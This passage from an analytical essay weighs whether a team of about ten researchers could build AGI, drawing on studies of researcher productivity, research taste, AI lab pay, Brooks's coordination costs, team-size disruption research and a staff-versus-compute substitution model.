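Despite the essay's dismissive tone, Yudkowsky thought that the "mob" of ordinary researchers might produce AGI by keeping and sharing their lucky successes, much as evolution had produced human intelligence. He denied only that any one of them could do it alone and on purpose. He also allowed that a breakthrough could bring people of Norvig's calibre back to the problem. LLMs have since done this, so his low opinion of the AGI researchers of 2008 is a poor guide to the people working on AGI now.

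James Miller, an economist, replied that most of the benefit of innovation comes from gradual improvement. He thought fifty people who could barely earn a master's degree in chemistry would be far more valuable for that kind of work than one person as clever as Yudkowsky. He expected AGI to grow out of small improvements to services like Google's search engine.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, asked whether a fifty-fold difference between the weakest and strongest mathematicians or programmers would be surprising, at least in developing new techniques. He then distinguished the claim that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would do better than six geniuses from the claim that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. Miller answered that passable programmers contribute in either case. Another commenter was confident that the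 four geniuses and their assistants would do best, followed by the six geniuses and then the 2,000 programmers.

That order is impossible if a team's output is just the sum of its members' work. Suppose a genius is worth *g* passable people and an assistant is worth one. The four geniuses with 200 assistants beat the six geniuses only if 4*g* + 200 > 6*g*, so *g* must be below 100. The six beat the 2,000 passable people only if 6*g* > 2,000, so *g* must be above 333. Anyone who accepts the commenter's order has to believe that geniuses and assistants do different jobs.

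Four geniuses with 200 people to help them would probably do better than six geniuses alone. Going from six geniuses to four lowers the expected ability of the best one by only about a quarter of a standard deviation within that group, and the remaining four no longer have to do their own routine work. This seems right to me for most research, but it supports having a small group of leaders in a large team rather than having a small team.

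### Choosing the right ten

The best-of-ten example also assumes that a team can find ten people from a pool 3 SD above average. Suppose it uses a test whose scores correlate with research ability at 0.5, which would be very good for a hiring test, and selects ten people who score 3 SD above average on it. Their ability will average only 1.5 SD above the mean, and the best of them should be at about 2.8. The best of the thousand average researchers would then be better than the best of the ten. The correlation would have to be above 0.7 to reverse that result.

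Ben Goertzel, who ran his own AGI project, doubted that Yudkowsky could make such judgements. In the replies to *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he wrote that Yudkowsky might be good at recognising his own style of thinking and bad at recognising others, and that nobody knew which style would lead to AGI. Hanson had argued the day before that if the people with the best reputations also seemed the cleverest to Yudkowsky, this might only show that he judged cleverness the same way as everyone else.

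Yudkowsky acknowledged this point, but replied that some things are hard to fake, such as a conversation about mathematics. He also said he was making only broad distinctions, not ranking twenty similar candidates for a job. That is a fair defence of rejecting the creationist, though Goertzel didn't accept even that. But a team that wants the ten best people in the world has to make fine distinctions.

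In a later online discussion, someone suggested that the Singularity Institute recruit from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American defence research agency. "Not nearly high-end enough," Yudkowsky replied. He wanted medallists from the mathematics and programming olympiads, other young stars, older ones with experience, and as much variety as he could fit into a very small group. A former informatics olympiad contestant, by then a doctoral student, argued that many of the skills that win olympiads apply to small problems, and doubted that they carry over to building a body of work, seeing analogies between theories or predicting which direction will pay off. The student had also met plenty of brilliant people at Google.

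There is decent evidence on the mathematical half of this dispute. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed the careers of people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point a competitor scored, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. A gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten programme.

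Olympiads do identify future mathematicians. AI research is different because much of it consists of deciding which experiments to run, while olympiad contestants are given problems that somebody has already solved. Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, was a champion competitive programmer. Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, had only a bachelor's degree and no comparable contest record, so a recruiter looking only for medals would have missed him.

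### How unequal researchers are

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in an index of chemistry and 1,325 in a history of physics. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred authors with one paper there are about 25 with two and one with ten. If the pattern holds for authors with up to a hundred papers, the 6% with at least ten write about 45% of the papers.

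William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 how such large differences might arise from small ones. He listed eight abilities needed to publish a paper, including finding a good problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop. If productivity is the product of these abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will be about 26 times (1.5⁸) as productive.

This kind of inequality, often cited in favour of small teams, favours them only if they can tell in advance who the productive people are. Under Lotka's law, the top output in a randomly chosen group grows roughly in proportion to the group's size, so the best of a thousand would produce about a hundred times as much as the best of ten. With the bell curve, the best of a thousand was only 1.7 SD above the best of ten. The more unequal researchers are, the more a large organisation gains by hiring widely and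 seeing who turns out to be exceptional.

Paper counts are also a crude measure of ability. Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author alone, which inflated the totals of people who ran laboratories.

Experiments on programmers avoid that problem by giving everyone the same task. A famous 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman and colleagues found that the slowest of twelve experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. But some of them worked at a terminal while others waited for a computer to process their jobs in batches, and they didn't all use the same language. In 1999, Lutz Prechelt reanalysed the data along with times from many other experiments. He compared the typical member of the slowest quarter with the typical member of the fastest quarter, and usually found that the slower one took two to three times as long, and rarely more than four times.

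Comparing quarters leaves out the extremes, which a team of ten would hire from. The tasks were also small and came with instructions, so they didn't test whether people could decide what was worth writing.

#### The spread of research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to quantify that kind of judgement. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assigns the median researcher at an AGI company a research taste of 1, and originally assigned the best researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.7. Eli Lifland has since raised his estimate for the latter to 4 after seeing early results from an evaluation of research taste, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo also uses 4, and Brendan Halstead uses 4.35.

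The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the three work together and had little data. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe an earlier survey of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Their median answer was 6.25 times, while the forecasters had guessed 4 beforehand. Better selection of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else.

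The eight were guessing, because nobody has ever seen a company where every researcher is as good as the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising everyone at a real company to the level of its best researcher would speed up research by only about 2.5 times, because such companies already have some excellent people. Their group says that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

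*Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a related model, gives taste a more literal meaning. Each research team has a pool of possible experiments with different expected gains. A team with a taste of 4 draws four at random and runs the one that has the highest expected gain for the time it takes, while a team with a taste of 1 draws one and runs it.

On this view, a team with poor taste can compensate by running all four experiments and keeping the best, which takes roughly four times as much compute. Taste therefore matters most to a team with enough compute for only a few experiments, although it doesn't help a team that has too little compute to run even the experiment it needs.

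A fourfold spread in taste is also small compared with the differences in size between AI companies. In the AI Futures model, research effort is the average taste of a company's researchers multiplied by the rate at which the company runs experiments. If taste is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and the best researcher in a thousand has four times the median taste, the average is about 1.1 times the median. A company staffed entirely with such people would make about 3.6 times as much progress as an ordinary company that ran the same experiments. To run the same experiments, a team of ten would need the same compute and a way to do all the engineering.

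They would also be very hard to hire. If one researcher in a thousand is that good, a population of 10,000 researchers would contain only ten.

Averaging probably understates the effect of the best researchers, though, since they often choose directions for everyone else. If one researcher with a taste of 4 decides what a thousand colleagues work on, the whole company gets much of the benefit, which is an advantage for large companies.

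Researchers may soon be able to measure taste directly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts. In one test, an AI model is given the description of a machine-learning experiment and the results of earlier experiments in the same series, and predicts the score. The best models have closed half the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the previous score, and the error that no forecaster could avoid. Giving the same test to a few hundred human researchers would provide much better evidence of how much their taste varies than the opinions of eight friends.

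### The pay offers of 2025

Miller had proposed a simpler test in 2008, which was to look at pay. If some engineers are worth fifty times as much as others, he argued, employers should be willing to pay them fifty times as much. He didn't know whether Google ever did. Other commenters thought pay was a poor measure, because engineers will often accept a few times the average salary even if they are worth far more.

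Employers now pay such multiples. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for an ordinary researcher at a frontier laboratory and more than $30 million for a star there. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly accepted a package worth $250 million over four years.

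These offers are good evidence that Meta's managers believed in the value of a few individuals, but much weaker evidence that those individuals were a hundred times as good as their colleagues. Epoch AI points to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect: when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able people can't replace it, a small difference in quality can produce a very large difference in pay. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by only 0.12 seconds, but few people remember the runner-up.

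A researcher whose judgement made OpenAI's $50 billion of compute for 2026 just 1% more productive would be worth $500 million to the company that year.

Epoch AI also gives an example of why hiring more researchers may not make up for lower quality. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all get insights from the same two. But the example depends on that overlap. If they learned from different experiments, two very good researchers could together get insights from four, more than the star.

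Some of the money paid for knowledge and management rather than research ability. Senior researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, so a company that hires them can learn from those experiments without paying for the compute. Many senior researchers also manage teams.

Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the main round of hiring. Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark brought Meta much closer to the leading companies, but Meta had not overtaken them by late 2026.

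A tenfold saving in a year is well above the threefold yearly gain that Byrnes reports for the field as a whole. But Llama 4 had been a disappointment, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what others already know, especially if it has just hired the people who know it. Meta also spent about $70 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres. The episode suggests that a rich company can become competitive again with a few dozen people and a great deal of compute, but it offers little evidence that the people could have done it without the compute.

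### Separating people from their positions

The same difficulty affects almost all the evidence about exceptional researchers. Researchers who are known to be good get more compute, better colleagues and first choice of problems, so they produce more. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have much will receive more. Even if two researchers start out equally able, a lucky early result can leave one of them with a far better record.

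Agarwal and Gaule's olympiad data give some idea of how much circumstances matter. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and received 56% fewer citations. Mathematicians need little equipment, so the gap is probably at least as large in a field that requires a data centre.

Unexpected deaths allow a cleaner comparison, since they remove a person for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and early. In 2010 they reported that the stars' co-authors then published 5–8% less, adjusted for journal quality, than similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. The decline lasted, and it depended more on how close the co-authors' topics were to the star's than on whether they had worked in the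 same place, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

A second study, by Azoulay and other colleagues in 2019, looked at the fields of 452 stars who had died. After a star's death, former collaborators contributed less to the field, but people who had never worked with the star contributed about 8% more. Many were newcomers, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently they had been reluctant to compete with the star.

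Both results can be true. Stars help the people around them, but they also hold positions in which other people would have done good work. If ten stars left the large companies to start their own, those companies would therefore be weakened less than the stars' records suggest, and would be harder to beat in a race to AGI.

The best evidence that people matter more than resources comes from Germany. Fabian Waldinger compared university departments that lost scientists when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome staff with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals was still visible decades later. Losing star scientists did the most harm, largely because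 stars had attracted other good scientists.

Money can replace a bombed laboratory within a few years, but a group of excellent people takes much longer to rebuild. To that extent, Waldinger's result supports those who put talent first. But many of the dismissed scientists could continue their work wherever they found a post, and a theoretical physicist needed little more than a blackboard. A researcher who leaves OpenAI to start a ten-person company, by contrast, loses access to the chips used in the work.

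## What larger teams gain and lose

A researcher who leaves a large laboratory to start a ten-person company loses thousands of colleagues. How much this matters depends on whether the work of building AGI can be divided among many people working at once. Wilson and Corwin disagreed about this in 2005.

Wilson thought AGI was very hard to understand and even harder to explain. He also thought it didn't divide well into modules, parts that people can build while knowing only how the other parts connect to theirs. If all of that is true, one person has to understand the whole core design, and extra designers mostly take up the architect's time. Wilson had tried to design an AGI with other people, and reported that it worked only for trivial designs, at least while the field was so young. He still thought the architect could have a team to write the code and design the supporting systems.

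Wilson's claim about modules may be true of minds but not of the programs that produce them. Nobody can cleanly separate the part of a trained LLM that handles French from the rest, so a manager couldn't assign it to one engineer. But people don't have to write that part. They write the program that trains the network, and that program divides fairly well. One group can work on moving data between chips while another filters text.

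Corwin replied that he couldn't think of anyone who had produced both the innovative theory and the complex final design of an important technology. Even when one person designs a program, its parts often interact in ways the designer didn't expect. People also get stuck, run out of ideas or drift towards the problems they enjoy, and someone working alone has nobody to point out a conceptual mistake. Corwin granted that AI needs more central planning than most software, but he wanted several people working on the core.

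He overstated the history a little. In 1963 Control Data announced the 6600, which became the fastest computer in the world. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, complained in a memo that the laboratory behind it had only 34 people, "including the janitor". Seymour Cray led the design, but his colleague James Thornton worked out much of the detail, which is close to Wilson's picture of an architect with helpers.

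Corwin's point about getting stuck is stronger, but two or three good colleagues can solve most of that problem. It is a reason to prefer ten people to one, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a thousand would be better than ten.

### Ten kinds of specialist

Stephen Reed worked at Cycorp, the company building Lenat's collection of common-sense knowledge. In *Development models*, Reed (2005) wrote that he too had once hoped a single motivated person could build an AGI from published research and open-source software. After six years at Cycorp, he instead expected the job to take a large, integrated team "because specialized knowledge is key", and he thought an inventor working alone could get trapped in any one specialty.

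Reed listed ten specialties at the company. Most of them still exist at AI laboratories, though the work has changed.

| Specialty at Cycorp in 2005 | At a frontier laboratory today |
|---|---|
| Programming close to the operating system | Remains, largely to get more work out of the chips |
| Lisp programming for servers | Remains, in other languages |
| Java programming for user interfaces | Remains, in other languages |
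| Programming of logical inference | Mostly gone; "inference" now usually means running a trained model |
| Linguistics | Mostly gone, since models learn language from text |
| Philosophy, to express common-sense facts in a formal language | Gone in that form; experts now write and grade training tasks |
| Management by people who know AI and the sponsors' needs | Remains |
| Proposal writing | Remains in part, but investors and customers now provide most of the money |
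| System administration | Remains, on a far larger scale |
| Personnel, finance and general administration | Remains |

The three specialties that have mostly disappeared were the ones closest to Cyc's idea of how intelligence works. In 2005 they would have been the hardest for an outsider to acquire, but a change of paradigm then made them nearly useless for building general systems. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs another new paradigm, much of what people at OpenAI know about training LLMs could become nearly useless too, which would help a small newcomer. The newcomer would still need most of the other skills on the list, but it could buy some of them, such as system administration, from a cloud provider.

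Reed's "large" team, Cycorp, was also small by present standards. It had about 50 staff, roughly half of them programmers. Reed argues that AGI requires several kinds of experts, and that a group of 50 has room for at least one of each.

He later returned to something like his original plan. *Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur*, a conference profile, says that he worked at Cycorp for seven years and then founded Texai, a startup intended to build an English dialogue system that would learn to improve itself. In a message that Ratcliff quotes, Reed describes assembling the system from other people's software libraries, a public version of Cyc's knowledge and several free dictionaries. Neither Cyc nor Texai became a general intelligence, so we can't tell from his experience which staffing plan was better.

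### What coordination costs

Watson also asked Frederick Brooks why programming was so hard to manage. Brooks had run the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers, and he answered later in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975). More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. The system was late, cost several times the estimate and performed badly until IBM had released several versions.

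Brooks starts his explanation with the person-month, a unit managers use as if people and months were interchangeable. They are interchangeable for picking cotton, because pickers can divide a field without talking to one another, but adding people can't shorten a nine-month pregnancy. Programmers can divide their work, but then have to spend time keeping the parts consistent and training newcomers.

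If everyone in a group of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, n(n−1)/2 pairs have to coordinate. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Suppose each pair has to talk for ten minutes a week. Each person would spend an hour and a half a week talking in the group of ten, and about 166 of the week's 168 hours in the group of a thousand. With a 40-hour work week, the group's output would peak at about 120 people, who would spend half their time talking and together do the work of 60.

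Brooks's best-known conclusion is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have four months for a job but take two months to do the first month's work. Nine person-months of work remain, so the manager hires two more people to finish on time. One of the original three spends the third month training them. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and the team of five can do only five in the month left. Dividing the work among five people instead of three and testing it more thoroughly add to the delay.

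Brooks's warning is about hiring late. A project can avoid some of the trouble by hiring early, but some steps still have to happen in order. Brooks gave a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. If extra programmers only speed up the coding, even an unlimited number would shorten the project by no more than a sixth.

Large organisations can function because most pairs of members don't talk to each other. If a thousand people work in a hundred teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 4,500 pairs within teams and 4,950 between leaders, together less than 2% of the 499,500 possible pairs. But this only works if the other nine members of each team can do their jobs without knowing what happens elsewhere, which Wilson denied.

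#### A few minds in charge of the design

Brooks's views were closer to Wilson's than his experience of huge projects might suggest. He thought the most important quality of a system was conceptual integrity, meaning that every part reflects the same set of design ideas. He preferred to leave out a good feature if it didn't fit those ideas. He argued that to achieve this unity, the design must come from one person or a very few people who agree.

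Brooks learned this from a mistake on OS/360. The manager in charge of its design had ten good people and said they could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised to do it on time with 150 people who would otherwise be idle. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, the result was much worse, and he estimated that its lack of unity added a year to the debugging.

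Brooks judged that ten people would have done better than the 150 did on the part of the project that most needed a single view. IBM never tried it that way, so nobody knows whether the ten would have kept to their schedule.

For the rest of the work, Brooks borrowed a proposal from Harlan Mills, an IBM researcher, to organise programmers like a surgical team. One "surgeon" designs and writes the program. A less experienced copilot knows all the code and argues about the design. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. A project with twenty such teams can employ 200 people but coordinate only the twenty surgeons, which reduces the number of pairs of people who may need to confer from 19,900 to 190. A chief architect still has to keep the whole system consistent.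 Brooks could cite only one small trial of the method, although it went extremely well.

#### Why ten people may be too slow

Brooks liked small, sharp teams but thought they were too slow for really big systems. He imagined ten people taking on OS/360, and generously assumed that each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and that needing less communication made them seven times as productive again. The 5,000 person-years of work would still take them 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years. Brooks thought the system might well be obsolete by then.

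The calculation is more of a problem for the race claim than for the first-build claim, since a team can take ten years if nobody else is close. It also depends on the figure of 5,000 person-years, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for AGI. Byrnes's upper guess is 30 person-years from a new paradigm's first impressive results, which would take ten ordinary people three years.

A small group might also have less to build than a company does. Brooks used this difference to explain stories about two programmers in a garage beating a large team. He wrote that turning a working program into a product that strangers can use, test and repair takes at least three times as much work as writing it, and that making it fit into a larger system triples the work again. A team that wants to show that AGI is possible can skip the work of turning its programs into products. It probably still has to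 make them fit together, because a training system consists of many programs.

### Scientists in small and large teams

Scientific papers offer far more cases than the history of software. In a dataset of 19.9 million papers, the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which doesn't require a laboratory, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. In the 1950s, the most heavily cited papers were more likely to come from one person than from a team. But by 2000, a science or engineering paper by a team was 6.3 times as likely as one by a single author to receive at least 1,000 citations.

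Some of that advantage may come from good projects attracting collaborators. These figures are evidence against Wilson's lone architect, but 3.5 people is still a very small team, and a ten-person AGI project would be larger than almost all the teams in the data.

Teams may have grown because there is more to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, points out that inventors have to study for years to reach the frontier of knowledge. As knowledge grows, they can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need partners. American patents fit this explanation. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, though Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't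 a random sample.

Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and by one account he may have been the only person in the world who could. Adding Faggin helped them more than adding a hundred other engineers would have.

Jones also found that teams are larger in fields where patents build on more layers of earlier patents. A new paradigm that makes much of the old knowledge irrelevant should therefore reduce the number of specialists a project needs, at least at first.

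#### Do small teams have the more original ideas?

Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a paper that Nature published in 2019, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They wanted to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one, and used a measure called the disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

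F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the index is (6 − 2) / 20, or 0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later researchers stopped referring to the older work.

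The disruption index fell steadily as teams grew. In a 2017 draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans found that single authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but single authors were 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas.

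A low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant. One of their examples of developing work is an experiment that won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize for producing Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier. Building the first AGI from a known idea would be the same kind of achievement. So even if small teams do disrupt more, that favours the insight claim, not the first-build claim.

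It isn't clear that larger teams produce less disruptive work. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue that the index falls when reference lists get longer, whatever the paper contains. Each added reference brings in more later papers that cite that reference, which raises R and pushes the score towards zero. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA had two authors and cited six works. The 2001 paper on the human genome had more than 200 authors and cited 452. The first scores 0.96 and the second −0.017, but their scores would probably have been quite different even if the papers had been equally original. In an analysis of 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had only a very small effect on the index, and that the effect became positive at eight authors.

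In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that their critics had counted citations for only five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract citations. When Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for the length of the reference list, large teams looked more disruptive over five years but less disruptive over ten or more.

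Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, then tested the same point by randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single authors. With the shortened lists, disruption rose with team size, even when they counted thirty years of citations. They also devised a version of the index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the new index ranks prize-winning papers above ordinary ones far more reliably than the original.

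That last test is weaker than it looks, because a paper can score higher on the new index just by being cited more. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper's reference, 10 others cite the new paper, and none cite both. The new paper scores 10/110, or about 0.09. If 1,000 others cited it instead of 10, it would score about 0.91. Prize-winning papers and large teams' papers both tend to have many citations, so it is hard to tell how much the index adds to a citation count.

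But the deletion test doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the original finding depends heavily on the length of the reference lists. That leaves little reason to expect a small group to be more original just because it is small. The evidence is weakest for computing, the field that matters most here. It was one of the few fields where Wu and colleagues' pattern didn't consistently hold, possibly because their data left out conference papers, where AI researchers publish most of their work.

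### Many people looking for the same idea

Even without meetings, a thousand researchers may produce much less than a hundred times what ten do, because some of them will find the same things. Suppose each has a 1% chance of finding a particular idea in a year, independently of the others. Ten people together have a 9.6% chance of finding it, and a hundred have a 63% chance. A thousand are almost certain to find it, but about ten of them will do so separately, and nine of those will have duplicated the work.

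People are less likely to duplicate each other's discoveries when an idea is harder to find. If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of finding it, ten people have a 0.01% chance and a thousand have about 1%, so the larger group is about a hundred times as likely to succeed. If Byrnes's simple core of intelligence is that hard to find, having many more people search for it should be a big advantage.

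That argument holds only if people search independently, and a thousand people at one company who all work on improving LLMs do not. If the missing idea lies outside LLMs, almost none of them are looking in the right place. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, suggested in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, knowing that most will fail.

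Whether or not small teams are more original, a forecaster should separate the chance that at least one small team finds the insight from the chance that a particular team does. If 200 independent groups each have a 0.5% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, even though any particular group will almost certainly fail.

Economists who study growth use one number to measure how much researchers duplicate each other's work. In 1995 Charles Jones (a different economist from the Jones who studied patents) proposed that the flow of new ideas is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow of ideas. The lower λ is, the more work they duplicate and the less the flow increases.

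| λ | How much faster 1,000 researchers produce ideas than 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 3 times |

The selected researchers from the earlier example, who each did the work of eight average people, could make up for some of this. If they have ideas that average researchers wouldn't have had, the factor of eight multiplies the whole group's output, and ten of them would produce more than a thousand average researchers whenever λ is below about 0.45. If they only do the same work eight times as fast, they duplicate each other's work as much as anyone else would, so ten of them count as 80 people and produce less than the thousand at any λ above zero.

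Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. The number of researchers has grown along with compute and the stock of known methods, so it is hard to say which of them produced the progress. A single λ also can't be right for every kind of work, since two people who label different pictures don't duplicate each other's work.

### Which parts of a frontier model split well

Data work is the easiest to divide among many people. One group can clean web pages while another writes coding problems for the later stages of training, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. Evaluation also divides well, since different people can write tests of chemistry knowledge and spreadsheet skills. On this kind of work, a thousand people can do roughly a hundred times as much as ten.

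Infrastructure work is harder to divide, but it needs many people. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Software handled almost all of them automatically, but people had to write that software first. A small team without it would spend much of its time restarting the run.

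Work on improving the model itself is hard to divide. Different groups can test different changes on small models, but the gains don't simply multiply when the changes are combined. In Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected, on a logarithmic scale. Somebody has to decide which changes belong together, which is Brooks's argument for an architect.

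The main training run can barely be split among people. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so more chips can speed up the run but more staff can't. A single fault can also cause problems throughout the run. In a video discussion in April 2025, OpenAI staff described several apparently separate problems during the training of GPT-4.5 that all came from one bug in a function that adds up numbers. When they had voted on the likely cause, the correct explanation came last.

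Sam Altman said in the same discussion that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people to build. He then asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything the company now knew. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the GPT-4.5 run, guessed five to ten people.

Those five to ten people would have OpenAI's code, chips and experience, and would already know that the method works. The estimate is good support for the copying claim, at least for insiders. It also suggests that most of the hundreds of people were there to find out what to do and to build the tools, and that running the training takes few people.

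Large laboratories can also use small teams. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company had grown from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there, with little central planning. He had seen three or four competing prototypes of Codex, a coding agent, before a team of about 17 people built and launched the product in seven weeks. He also found half a dozen software libraries that did much the same job. This duplication is wasteful, and it is what a low λ looks like inside a company. But the Codex team could move at a small team's speed while using OpenAI's models and chips, which an independent group of 17 would have lacked.

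## How staff, talent and computing power replace one another

A small team without OpenAI's chips would have to make up for them with the quality of its people. Economists have a standard formula for how well one input makes up for a shortage of another, and it can serve as a first approximation for research too:

Y = [aL^r + (1−a)C^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, the rate at which a laboratory makes progress. L is labour, or staff effort, and C is the compute available for research. The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and a higher a means that labour matters more. The exponent r determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1−r). If staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants the same output at the lowest cost will use about s% more compute per person.

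When s is close to zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When s is very high, a laboratory with enough of one input needs almost none of the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When s is exactly 1, r is zero and 1/r is undefined, but the formula approaches Y = L^a × C^(1−a) as r approaches zero.

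### A laboratory with a fiftieth of the staff

In this example, a large laboratory's staff, compute and output each equal 1, and a is 0.5. A small rival has the same compute but a fiftieth of the staff, so C is 1 and L is 0.02.

If s is 0.5, r is −1. Then L^r is 1/0.02, or 50, and C^r is 1. Their average is 25.5, and raising that to the power −1 gives about 0.04, so the small laboratory progresses at about 4% of the large one's rate. The figure is 14% if s is 1 and 33% if s is 2. To do what the large laboratory does in one year, the small one would need about twenty-five years if s is 0.5, seven if s is 1 and three if s is 2. A low s therefore doesn't rule out the first-build claim, but it nearly rules out the race claim.

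Suppose that each person in the small laboratory is worth five of the rival's. This is a little more than the AI Futures forecasters' guess for the taste of the best researcher in a thousand. L then rises to 0.1, and output to 0.43, 0.32 or 0.18. Talent helps most when s is low, because people are then the scarce input.

The picture changes if the small laboratory is short of compute instead.

| Compared with the large laboratory | s = 2 | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
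|---|---|---|---|
| A fiftieth of the staff, equal compute | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| The same, with each person worth five | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Equal staff, a fiftieth of the compute | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| The same, with each person worth five | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| A fiftieth of both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The same, with each person worth five | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If a is 0.5, losing 98% of the compute does as much damage as losing 98% of the staff, but talent can't reliably make up for the lost compute. If s is 2, a laboratory with a fiftieth of the compute and people five times as good produces more than its rival. If s is 0.5, the same people raise its output only from 0.0392 to 0.0398, and even infinitely able people couldn't raise it above 0.04. People who think a few brilliant researchers could overcome a shortage of chips are in effect assuming that s is well above 1.

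The last two rows are closest to a real small team, which usually has few people and few chips. Without better people, its output is 2% of the rival's for any value of s, and people five times as talented would roughly double that. But the rival may have the better people. Epoch AI points out in an article that laboratories with a lot of compute can also outbid others for researchers, and that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

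#### The weight and the meaning of talent

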